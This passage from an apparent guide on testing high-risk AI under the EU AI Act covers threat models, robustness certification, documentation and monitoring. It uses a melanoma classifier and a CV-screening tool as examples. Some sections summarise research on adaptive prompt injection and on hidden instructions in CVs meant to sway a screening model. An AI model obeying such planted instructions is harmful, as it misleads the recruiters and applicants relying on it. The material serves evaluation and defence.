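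Some providers can instead rely on the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Parliament and Council, they can do so only to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment under that law should also consider attempts by unauthorised parties to interfere with the AI system, so a provider can't use this route to ignore attacks on the model. The melanoma company can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Devices Regulation.

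### The threat model

A tester can't try every possible attack. A *threat model* limits the task by stating what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, similarly includes the attacker's objectives and the parts of the system open to attack.

An attacker may see only the system's answers (*black-box* access), know the model, its training data and its defences (*white-box* access), or have something in between. The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. If an attack needs 10,000 tries and the melanoma company limits each clinic to 200 photographs a day, an attacker with one login would need 50 days, which would also give the company time to notice.

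Testers need some way to choose which attacks to try, because a laboratory with a few months for an assessment can't examine all the published research. According to ISO/IEC's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a proposal for an international standard, about 2,750 research papers published from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic weakness in ordinary software.

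The proposal would select attacks by *attack potential*, a score that adds up the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. For low-risk products, testers would concentrate on black-box attacks that need little skill. For an automated shop till, where a customer might disguise an expensive item as a cheap one, they would focus on attacks that researchers have shown to work on physical objects. For self-driving cars, they would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its defences.

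This is a good way to avoid wasting effort, but the severity of harm is a poor guide to whether anyone has a motive to attack. Judged by severity alone, the melanoma classifier would seem to belong in the same class as the car, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, but few people would gain anything from making it miss one. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a threat model should also explain why anyone would attack the system.

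A provider has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. For instance, it might assume that nobody outside the company can study the model. That assumption is hard to defend if the model runs on the doctor's phone, because anyone with a copy of the app may be able to extract the model.

### Measured resistance

Once the company has set the threat model, it can run attacks that fit the model and count how many succeed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft discussed in earlier sections, suggests measuring the share of inputs that an AI system misclassifies when each input is changed by up to a fixed amount.

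Suppose the software finds 95 of 100 melanomas in unaltered photographs. One attack makes it miss 15 of those 95, and another makes it miss 22. If the company reports the attacks separately, it will report recall of 80% under the first and 73% under the second. But an attacker can try both, and if at least one attack works on 28 of the 95, recall falls to 67%.

Even 67% is an optimistic estimate. A stronger attack could lower the figure, but no attack could raise it, because the 28 known failures would remain. The score therefore depends on the testers' skill as well as on the software, so a company that hires less skilled testers will get a better one.

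### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* uses a mathematical proof to avoid this dependence on the testers. For a given photograph, the proof shows that no change up to a stated size can alter the software's answer, including changes nobody has thought of.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a precise guarantee of this kind for *randomised smoothing*, a method that works with large neural networks. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

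g(x) = the answer c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original classifier, ε is the noise and σ is its strength. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method works because a small change to the photograph shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so a clear majority for one answer can't disappear.

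With only two possible answers, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and the model classifies 90% of noisy copies as melanoma, R is about 0.32. The proof covers changes up to this size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so if an attacker changed them all equally, the proof would cover a change to each of only about a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step colour scale. It would cover larger changes if they were confined to a few pixels, but not a sticker or a pen mark across the mole.

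The company also has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least about 99.3%. This limits R to about 0.62, however stable the classifier is. More copies would allow a larger R, but each photograph would take longer to assess.

On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same size by removing the noise before classification. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured 74% accuracy under a standard suite of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Because the pictures and the permitted changes were different, comparing this result with the certified ones doesn't show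 how far measurements and proofs diverge.

The company can use both methods, with the same software and the same permitted changes, to find a range for recall under the worst attack. If it can prove that the software will detect 41 of the 100 melanomas under any permitted change, and the software still detects 67 under the company's attacks, then recall under the worst attack on this test set is between 41% and 67%. Better attacks or better proofs would narrow the range.

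A certificate proves that the answer won't change, but the answer can still be wrong. A program that labels every mole benign could be fully certified and still miss every melanoma. Smoothing can also blur details that the software needs. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether greater robustness has to reduce accuracy. If a certified classifier missed more melanomas in ordinary photographs, patients could be worse off in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a certificate as a general requirement.

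### Attackers who adapt

Since proofs cover so little, most evidence about resistance will come from running attacks and measuring the results. The simplest approach is a *static* evaluation, in which the tester runs a fixed set of attacks not tailored to the product's defence. In an *adaptive* evaluation, the tester studies the defence or its results and changes the attack accordingly.

Researchers have repeatedly found that defences which pass tests with fixed attacks fail against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. It argues that fixed attacks make a robust defence look "deceptively easy" to build, and that a thorough evaluation should also include human attackers.

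*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven existing defences against instructions hidden in material that a language model reads. Several of the strongest defences let through few of the attacks that were fixed in advance, but attackers who could observe the outcomes and revise their instructions succeeded up to 50% of the time.

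The pattern extends to image classifiers and to confidentiality. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that standard automated attacks, including the popular AutoAttack suite, severely overestimate the robustness of one newer family of classifier defences. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines whether an attacker can tell which data was used to train a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. One defence reduced a simple attacker's AUROC to 0.548, where 0.5 is pure guessing, but an attacker who knew about the defence reached 0.694.

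Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) found that its proposed defence for classifiers maintained its performance against two adaptive attacks and outperformed two rival defences. This is encouraging, but the defence's inventors ran the test, and someone else may find another attack that works.

Static tests are still a useful first check because they take little effort and a product that fails one is certainly vulnerable. But an assessor can learn little from a pass when attackers have reason to study the defence. The company should finish the defence first and then give it to testers who did not build it and who know how it works. It should also set their time and number of attempts in advance, because failing to find an attack in three months is much stronger evidence than failing to find one in an afternoon.

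### Who would attack the two products

The two example products show how much the threat model can vary.

| | Melanoma classifier | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A clinic that earns money from removing moles; a patient who wants an earlier appointment | An applicant who wants an interview |
| Goal | To get a harmless mole flagged | To get a higher score |
| What they can change | The skin, and the photograph if the app accepts uploads | The whole CV |
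| What they know | Little about the model, but the clinic sees each result | Little about the model, but they can share tips |
| Number of likely attackers | Few | Possibly thousands |

Patients and doctors have almost no reason to make the software miss a melanoma. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues named insurance fraud as a motive for attacking medical AI. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when the software flagged it, a dishonest clinic would want false alarms. The company should then measure how often an attacker can get a benign mole flagged, since recall under attack measures only how many melanomas the software still catches.

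Article 15(5) may not cover this fraud, because it refers to third parties and such a clinic is the deployer. But the fraud is predictable human behaviour, so the company could be expected to address it as foreseeable misuse under Article 9. If the app takes the photograph itself and refuses uploads, most clinics will find it hard to alter the image. A criminal who has already broken into the clinic's computers would find it easier to change the result on the screen than to alter the image, and ordinary security has to prevent that.

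Applicants, by contrast, have a strong motive to mislead the CV tool, and they write its entire input. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool shortlists 100. If 30 applicants who would otherwise miss the shortlist use a trick that works half the time, they will displace about 15 applicants who did not use it.

The firm has to decide what counts as an attack. Careers advisers routinely tell applicants to use the words of the vacancy, and an applicant who describes real experience in those words is not attacking the tool. Text that the tool reads but a recruiter can't see is much harder to defend. The firm could remove much of this problem by giving the model only the text visible on the page, but it would still have to test whether visible instructions can influence the score.

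### How much testing is proportionate

For the melanoma company, it seems enough to run known attacks that need little knowledge, check whether physical marks on the skin can trigger a false alarm, and test whether the product leaks patient data. The company should also check where its training data and pre-trained components come from, because one poisoned component could affect every clinic at once. Months of white-box attacks on pixels would be hard to justify while the company's test set has only 20 melanomas on dark skin. That would change if insurers began to pay according to the software's answer.

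The CV firm needs adaptive tests, preferably run by people outside the development team. It could set a limit in advance, for example that each tested attack must move fewer than 1% of unsuccessful applications onto the shortlist. If the testers apply one fully specified attack to 299 randomly drawn unsuccessful applications and none reaches the shortlist, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that this attack meets the limit. The claim doesn't cover attacks that applicants invent after the test, and a later section discusses when new attacks make retesting necessary.

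The assessment routes don't reflect how likely each system is to be attacked. A notified body will examine the melanoma classifier, which few people have reason to attack. The CV firm's tool may face thousands of attackers, but the firm chooses its own testers, their budget and the pass mark.

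## What the test record must contain

Assessors rarely watch tests, so they depend on what the provider wrote down. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider must draw up *technical documentation* before the system goes on the market. This documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this.

### What goes into the technical file

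The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the test record. Its item on testing covers the provider's procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It also requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

The Act doesn't define a test log. For the melanoma classifier, a useful log would have one line per photograph, with the patient's age, the software's score, its answer and the correct diagnosis. The report would summarise these results and draw a conclusion. A notified body could use the log to calculate recall at a different cut-off, or for patients over 65, without running the software again.

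The word "all" matters because a company can repeat a test until its software passes. Software with a true recall of 90% has only about a 3% chance of passing the earlier test, which allowed at most 12 misses on 200 melanomas. Over ten such tests, with new photographs each time, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of passing at least once. A file containing only the successful report would be badly misleading. But developers also run thousands of small automatic checks while building a product, and a signed report on each would benefit nobody. A sensible compromise is a report on every run against the final test set and a summary of the rest.

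Annex IV also requires information that helps an assessor interpret the results. The provider must identify the system's version, describe any pre-trained components, explain how it labelled its data, and give the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups. If it has not applied a harmonised standard, which it currently cannot do for accuracy and robustness, it must describe its own solution in detail.

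Annex IV requires a detailed description of risk management under Article 9, which requires the company to set thresholds in advance. A file that omits the threshold, or the date when the company chose it, can hardly demonstrate compliance, even though Annex IV itself doesn't mention thresholds. It also doesn't mention confidence bounds or conditions that a test left out.

Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, may provide this information in a simplified way. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission must create a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it but can still ask for further evidence.

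The melanoma company also needs documentation under medical device law. Article 11(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a single set of documents for both laws. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives use cases and examples for companies preparing one.

### What deployers see and how long the file lasts

Doctors and recruiters normally receive the instructions for use, not the technical file. Under Article 13, these instructions must cover the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", while Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups without that qualification.

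In the earlier example, the software found only 16 of 20 melanomas on dark skin. The company would struggle to explain why that figure was appropriate for its file but not for the instructions. A doctor who sees only the overall recall of 95% might trust an all-clear on dark skin too much. The instructions should preferably give the counts as well as the percentage, because a doctor can see from "16 of 20", but not from "80%", how little evidence there is.

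Under Article 18, the ten-year retention period for the file starts when the system goes on the market. Under medical device law, it starts when the last device covered by the same declaration of conformity goes on the market. If the melanoma company sells its product from 2028 to 2034, it must keep the file until 2044.

Some test data must be deleted much sooner. If the CV firm uses data on ethnic background under the special rule for detecting bias, it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period for the data ends, whichever comes first. The firm may then be unable to repeat its bias test, so before deleting the data it should record how many applicants were in each group, how many of them the tool shortlisted, and exactly how the firm compared the groups.

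### What a notified body can do

Besides reading the file, a notified body can demand more evidence and run its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary, remotely if appropriate.

The notified body may request access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Even without seeing the parameters, the body can submit photographs to the product and record the answers. It would need the parameters mainly for white-box attacks or to check certain mathematical proofs.

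A notified body's own test is most valuable if it uses photographs the company has never seen. Suppose the company reports a recall of 95%, but the product finds only 50 of the 60 melanomas in the notified body's collection. Software with a true recall of 95% would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so either the company's figure is wrong or the two collections differ in some important way. The notified body should keep its photographs secret, because a company that obtained them could train its next version on them. But such a collection is expensive to build, and a body that assesses many kinds of device can't easily have one for each.

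If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body can also visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems. It must carry out periodic audits and may run additional tests during them.

For the CV tool, by contrast, nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. A market surveillance authority can later demand the documentation and the data sets, and under Article 74 it can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. An equality body that suspects discrimination can also ask for the file, but according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, it should send its request to the market surveillance authority.

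These powers are strong, but an authority may never use them on a particular product. The CV firm could write a careless file and never be asked for it. If an authority does ask, perhaps after complaints from rejected applicants, the people who ran the tests may have left years ago. The firm would then have to defend their work using only the file.

### The test plan and the test report

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has a clause on testing that covers the test plan, real-world trials, and monitoring and reporting. Its wording may still change, because the German public enquiry on the CEN-CENELEC draft closed only on 11 November 2026.

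CEN-CENELEC defines a *test plan* as a detailed description of the objectives of testing and the means and schedule for achieving them. The plan belongs in the *risk management file*, the set of documents that the provider's risk work produces. Keeping it there lets a reader start from a risk, such as missed melanomas in dim rooms, and look for the test that addresses it. During testing, the provider monitors whether the testers are following the plan.

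Afterwards, a *test completion report* summarises the testing. Under the draft, this report "may contain statistical analysis", which seems too weak for a system with a probabilistic threshold. If the threshold is a recall of 90%, readers need at least the number of cases and the number of failures to judge the result.

These definitions come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international series of software testing standards. ISO/IEC (2025) explains how to apply the series to AI and matches the risks at each stage of a system's life to suitable test practices.

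The quality management standard, EN 18286, adds rules about how the provider organises this work. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires test plans to cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce the test. Documents need version control, and the provider must be able to link each version of the product to its evidence. A provider that pays a laboratory to run its tests remains responsible for them. The published version of the standard may differ in detail from the draft.

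The draft also distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the product meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether that specification is adequate for the intended purpose. If the melanoma company specifies 95% recall on sharp photographs and achieves it, the product passes verification. It could still fail validation, because doctors in busy practices take many photographs that aren't sharp.

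Another draft standard, prEN 18285, should make assessors more consistent in what they ask for. According to VDE, a German technology association, it will list the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act.

### A record of one melanoma test

The invented record below covers one test of whether the classifier finds enough melanomas. The company would need a similar record for false alarms.

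| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 1.4, including the app, the image checks and the cut-off that customers will get |
| Purpose of the test | To show that the product finds more than 90% of melanomas |
| Part of the intended domain | Adults of all skin types; photographs taken by clinic staff on supported phones |
| Sample | 200 melanomas from 200 patients, one photograph each, from 14 general practices and five hospitals; pathologists confirmed every diagnosis; no patient appears in the training data |
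| Definition of failure | The product doesn't flag the melanoma, or rejects the photograph |
| Threshold | Recall above 90% at 95% confidence, which allows at most 12 failures |
| Reason for the threshold | General practitioners without the software referred 84% of melanomas in a comparable sample; the company's dermatologists wanted a clear improvement on this |
| Date of the threshold | 3 February 2028; the company already knew that the product had found 94% of melanomas in an earlier development test |
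| Result | One run on 6 March 2028: 190 flagged, seven missed, three rejected; recall 95%, and above 91% at 95% confidence |
| Result by skin type | Lighter skin: 174 of 180; dark skin: 16 of 20, or at least about 60% at 95% confidence |
| Conditions left out | Tattooed skin, because the company found too few cases and has excluded it from the intended purpose; the oldest phones in the dimmest light, because the app refuses these photographs |
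| Residual risk | The product may miss about 8% of melanomas overall and up to 40% on dark skin |
| Decision | On 20 March 2028, the medical director accepted the overall risk but not the risk for dark skin, and blocked the sale until a larger test on dark skin |

The product passed its overall threshold, but the medical director stopped the sale because of the result on dark skin. The company should have set a separate threshold for dark skin before the test, and a notified body could ask why it didn't.

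The entry for the date the threshold was set also gives the development test result, because the date alone proves little. With both, a reader can judge whether the medical justification is convincing or the company chose a threshold it expected to pass.

A dishonest company could also backdate the plan. To rule out this suspicion, a company could give the plan to its notified body before the test or use a qualified electronic time stamp, whose date EU law presumes to be accurate. The AI Act requires neither, but a time stamp costs very little and would be especially useful to the CV firm, which has no notified body.

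The record should also name the person who accepted the risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality standard requires the provider to make a specific role responsible for approving measures against risk. If that person is a medical director whose bonus depends on an early launch, an assessor may reasonably want a second signature.

### Connecting tests to a conclusion

A finished file may contain hundreds of such records but no explanation of why, together, they show that the product is acceptable. An *assurance case* provides that explanation by stating a claim, arguing for it, and linking each step of the argument to evidence. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a *safety case*. The AI Act doesn't require one, but British regulators have long used them for hazardous industries, and the US Food and Drug Administration recommended them for new infusion pumps in 2014.

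For the melanoma classifier, the claim might be that the product finds more than 90% of melanomas in ordinary general practices. The argument could run as follows:

1. The product found 190 of 200 melanomas in the test.
2. The labels were correct.
3. The tested version is the one on sale.
4. The test photographs resemble those that general practitioners take.
5. The product therefore very probably finds more than 90% of melanomas in general practice.

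The test log supports the first step, the pathologists' reports support the second and the version records support the third. The fourth step is the weakest, because some of the photographs came from hospitals, where the melanomas may have been larger and the lighting better. The confidence bound in the record doesn't allow for this difference. Because the company has written out the argument, a reader can see which step to check most closely.

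Critics object that a company writing a safety case for its own product will look for evidence that the product is safe and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned of this confirmation bias in 2011 and noted the lack of good evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches. She suggested that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

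Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would think about what could go wrong. Other defenders have tried to build doubt into the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, ask writers to search for *defeaters*, reasons a step in the argument might be false, and to record how they dealt with each. In a similar approach from Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in the claim grows only as writers eliminate reasons to doubt it.

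These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a company can list easy doubts and leave out the hard ones. The method works better if someone with no stake in the launch supplies some of the doubts. A notified body can do this for the melanoma classifier, but the CV firm would have to hire an outsider or assign staff who didn't build the tool. Dropping the assurance case wouldn't remove the bias, since a company can be just as selective in its test reports, where the gaps are harder to see.

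In the melanoma argument, a reviewer could challenge the fourth step by asking for the results from the 14 general practices alone. If only 70 of the 200 melanomas came from those practices and the product found 63 of them, recall there would be 90%. At 95% confidence, the company could claim only that recall was above about 82%. It would then have to collect more melanomas from general practice or make a weaker claim.

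## When tests must be repeated

A test report describes one version of a product under the conditions of one period, and reflects what the testers knew at the time. The melanoma company may later retrain its model, doctors may start photographing other kinds of patients, or a researcher may publish a failure that nobody thought to test for. Any of these can make the old results unreliable, but the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only when the product or its intended purpose changes.

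### When the product changes

Article 43(4), in the European Commission's text, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*, even if only its current deployer continues to use it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a modification as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

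A change of purpose is often easy to recognise, for example if the company starts selling its software to patients. An effect on compliance is harder to judge. Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On that wording, almost any retraining would count, because nobody knows how a retrained model performs until someone tests it. The definition in Article 3 requires an actual effect, and an article takes precedence over a recital. Under either wording, the company has to retest its software to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

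Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If the melanoma company redesigns its login page, it has no reason to collect 200 new melanoma cases for testing. But it should measure recall again if the app starts compressing photographs more heavily, even though the model hasn't changed. The ISO/IEC draft on robustness also recommends checking that a neural network still meets its thresholds after being adapted to particular hardware, because the adaptation can alter its numerical precision.

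Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers recall by half a percentage point, recall falls from 95% to 90%, though no single update looks substantial. On a test set of 200 melanomas, half a point is one melanoma, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. A less burdensome precaution is to compare every new version with both its predecessor and the version originally assessed.

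### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Most medical classifiers don't learn in use, but planned updates to them can probably avoid reassessment too, because the definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan.

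The melanoma company could commit to a plan to retrain the model every six months on the same kinds of photograph and release the new version only if it misses at most 12 of 200 new melanomas, meets a separate threshold for dark skin and causes no more false alarms than before. In final guidance on similar plans, issued in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will test them and what effects they expect.

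A plan that says only "we will improve the model from time to time" covers any change without setting limits. An assessor can fairly ask which changes the plan allows, which tests each must pass, and what results would require a new assessment. By accepting a plan, a notified body in effect approves versions it may never see, so it should examine the test procedure at least as closely as the first result.

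Customers can also modify a product. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. This changes which applicants reach the shortlist, even though nobody has changed the code. The CV firm can prevent disputes by testing the whole range of settings it offers and blocking the rest. If an employer does become the provider, the amended article requires the firm to tell the employer about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, to give it access for testing.

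Planning works only if the provider can tell how its system has changed. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

### When a supplier updates the underlying model

Suppose the CV tool sends each application to a general-purpose language model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model with a newer version, the tool may rank applicants differently even though the CV firm has changed nothing.

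A model update can make a large difference. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Critics argued that the model had changed its usual answer rather than lost an ability. Newer models are far more capable, but a CV-screening firm would face the same problem if an update that improved the model overall also changed how it scored applications.

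The model is part of the CV tool, so replacing it changes the system. In Schnurr's view, whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A plan can specify the tests that a replacement has to pass, but it is doubtful how far anyone can foresee the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Such a plan suits a minor update from the same supplier better than a new generation of model. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on this. He wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime. That is reasonable, though his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer.

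Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments extended this requirement to AI models and made breaches of the paragraph subject to fines. But the article doesn't expressly require advance notice of updates, so the CV firm should negotiate for that, along with the right to keep using an unchanged version while it tests the next one.

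During that time, the firm can run both versions on the same 1,000 past applications. If their shortlists of 100 have only 85 names in common, the old test results no longer describe the product well. Some of the difference may be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the firm should also run the old version twice and count how many names change. If 15 names change between versions but only two between runs of the old one, the update is the likely cause. The comparison doesn't show which shortlist is better, so the firm still has to repeat its tests for bias and hidden instructions.

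If the supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the firm can run the same set of applications through the tool every day and suspend it if the scores change. Without either notice or this daily check, the firm can't know whether the product it is selling has changed.

### What the law requires after sale

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can judge whether the systems still comply. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The melanoma company may include these duties in the monitoring that medical device law already requires, as long as the protection is equivalent.

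Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another that uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the supplier of the first system recalibrates it, the alarms can get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities once they establish a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in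 a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that discovers a fatal error should therefore preserve the version that made it.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a patient dies after a missed melanoma, the company reports this under medical device law instead. The CV firm is more likely to have to report under Article 73, for example if its tool has unlawfully discriminated against older applicants.

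The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not these two articles, so their duties probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Detecting drift without diagnoses

A company can monitor its inputs for changes long before it learns whether the software's answers were right. It compares recent photographs with those it used for testing, by properties such as brightness, phone model and patients' ages, or by the scores the software gives them. Buscemi and colleagues include this method, called *drift detection*, among the checks an assessor can make under Article 15.

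Suppose 500 practices each send ten photographs a week, and 10% of the photographs normally come from dim rooms. The company then expects about 500 dim-room photographs a week. If 600 arrive one week, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, unless the extra ones all come from a few practices. The company can then apply its known failure rate for dim rooms or test more of these photographs.

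Input monitoring can miss a fall in performance, and it can raise an alarm when there has been none. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19, Ali Kore and colleagues found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to notice that the data had changed, and that detection depended heavily on sample size. A fall in the melanoma software's performance would be even harder to notice from the number of lesions it flags. At the cautious setting, it flags about 508 of the 5,000 lesions each week, nearly all of them benign. If it started missing twice as many melanomas, it would flag only about one fewer lesion every two weeks.

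### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

To notice such a fall, the company needs diagnoses, and it will want to look at them often. Suppose it runs an ordinary statistical test each month on that month's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Testing all the accumulated data each time reduces the chance of a false alarm, but that chance is still about 19% after ten tests and keeps rising with further tests. Staff who investigate repeated false alarms may ignore a real one.

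A *sequential test* allows the company to look after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War to save effort in inspecting military supplies. To compare a miss rate of 5% with one of 10%, the company calculates

L = (0.10/0.05)ᵐ × (0.90/0.95)ᶠ

where m is the number of confirmed melanomas that the software missed and f is the number it found. Each miss doubles L, and each melanoma found lowers it by about 5%. The company raises the alarm when L reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 5% or lower, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. With 8 misses among 50 confirmed melanomas, L is about 26, which is enough.

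### How long a doubled miss rate goes unnoticed

At 2 melanomas per 1,000 lesions, the 500 practices photograph about ten melanomas a week. If the software's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10% on the day the company starts the sequential test, the test raises the alarm after about 160 confirmed melanomas on average. How long that takes depends on how many diagnoses reach the company.

| Melanomas whose diagnosis reaches the company | Confirmed melanomas per week | Average time to the alarm | Extra melanomas missed by then |
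|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 16 weeks | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | About a year and a half | 40 |
| 5% | 0.5 | About six years | 160 |

These times are optimistic. Diagnoses of missed melanomas may arrive months late. Also, if the software has already worked well for a year, L will have fallen far below 1 and will take longer to reach 20. The company can avoid the second delay by resetting L to 1 whenever it falls lower, but this will cause an occasional false alarm over the years.

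The table also assumes that the company is as likely to hear about a missed melanoma as about one the software found. In practice, a flagged patient goes to a dermatologist and has a biopsy, while a patient given the all-clear goes home. If the company learns the diagnosis for 20% of the melanomas its software flags but only 4% of those it misses, a true miss rate of 5% looks like 1%, and a true rate of 10% looks like 2%. The company would believe its software was performing better than promised, and the alarm would probably never sound.

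Checking a random sample of the all-clears is hardly feasible, because only about one in 9,000 is a missed melanoma. The company would find more by asking dermatologists to review lesions that scored just below the cut-off, but this would overlook melanomas that the software scores well below it. Linking the company's records to a cancer registry, where the law allows it, could reveal those too, but with a delay. An assessor should ask how the company will learn about missed melanomas, because a monitoring plan based only on reported ones is of little use.

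With the CV tool, the firm may never learn the true outcome. Recruiters' decisions are a poor substitute because recruiters see the tool's scores first and may simply follow them, so agreement between the two could rise while both get worse. The firm could ask some recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. It can also repeat its changed-name tests on recent applications.

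### What the draft robustness standard asks for

The ISO/IEC draft requires companies to regularly collect data representative of current use and to check the network against the same thresholds as before release. Keeping the thresholds stops a company from lowering its standards when performance falls. The frequency of these checks must follow from the risk assessment. The draft says high-risk applications need more frequent checks but gives no intervals.

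If a product's life cycle includes a formal re-evaluation, the company must repeat the original tests and document any changes to the network and its domain. A network that continues to learn needs testing on old data as well as new. Otherwise, a classifier that has adapted to young customers in pharmacies might get worse at assessing older patients without anyone noticing.

The main difficulty is collecting fresh data. At two confirmed melanomas a week, the company would need almost two years to collect 200 from its own customers, and these would mostly be melanomas that the software had flagged. It seems reasonable to ask for weekly checks on inputs, a continuous sequential test on diagnoses as they arrive, and a full retest every year or two using melanomas from partner clinics that biopsy suspicious moles regardless of the software's output.

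### How often deployed systems get worse

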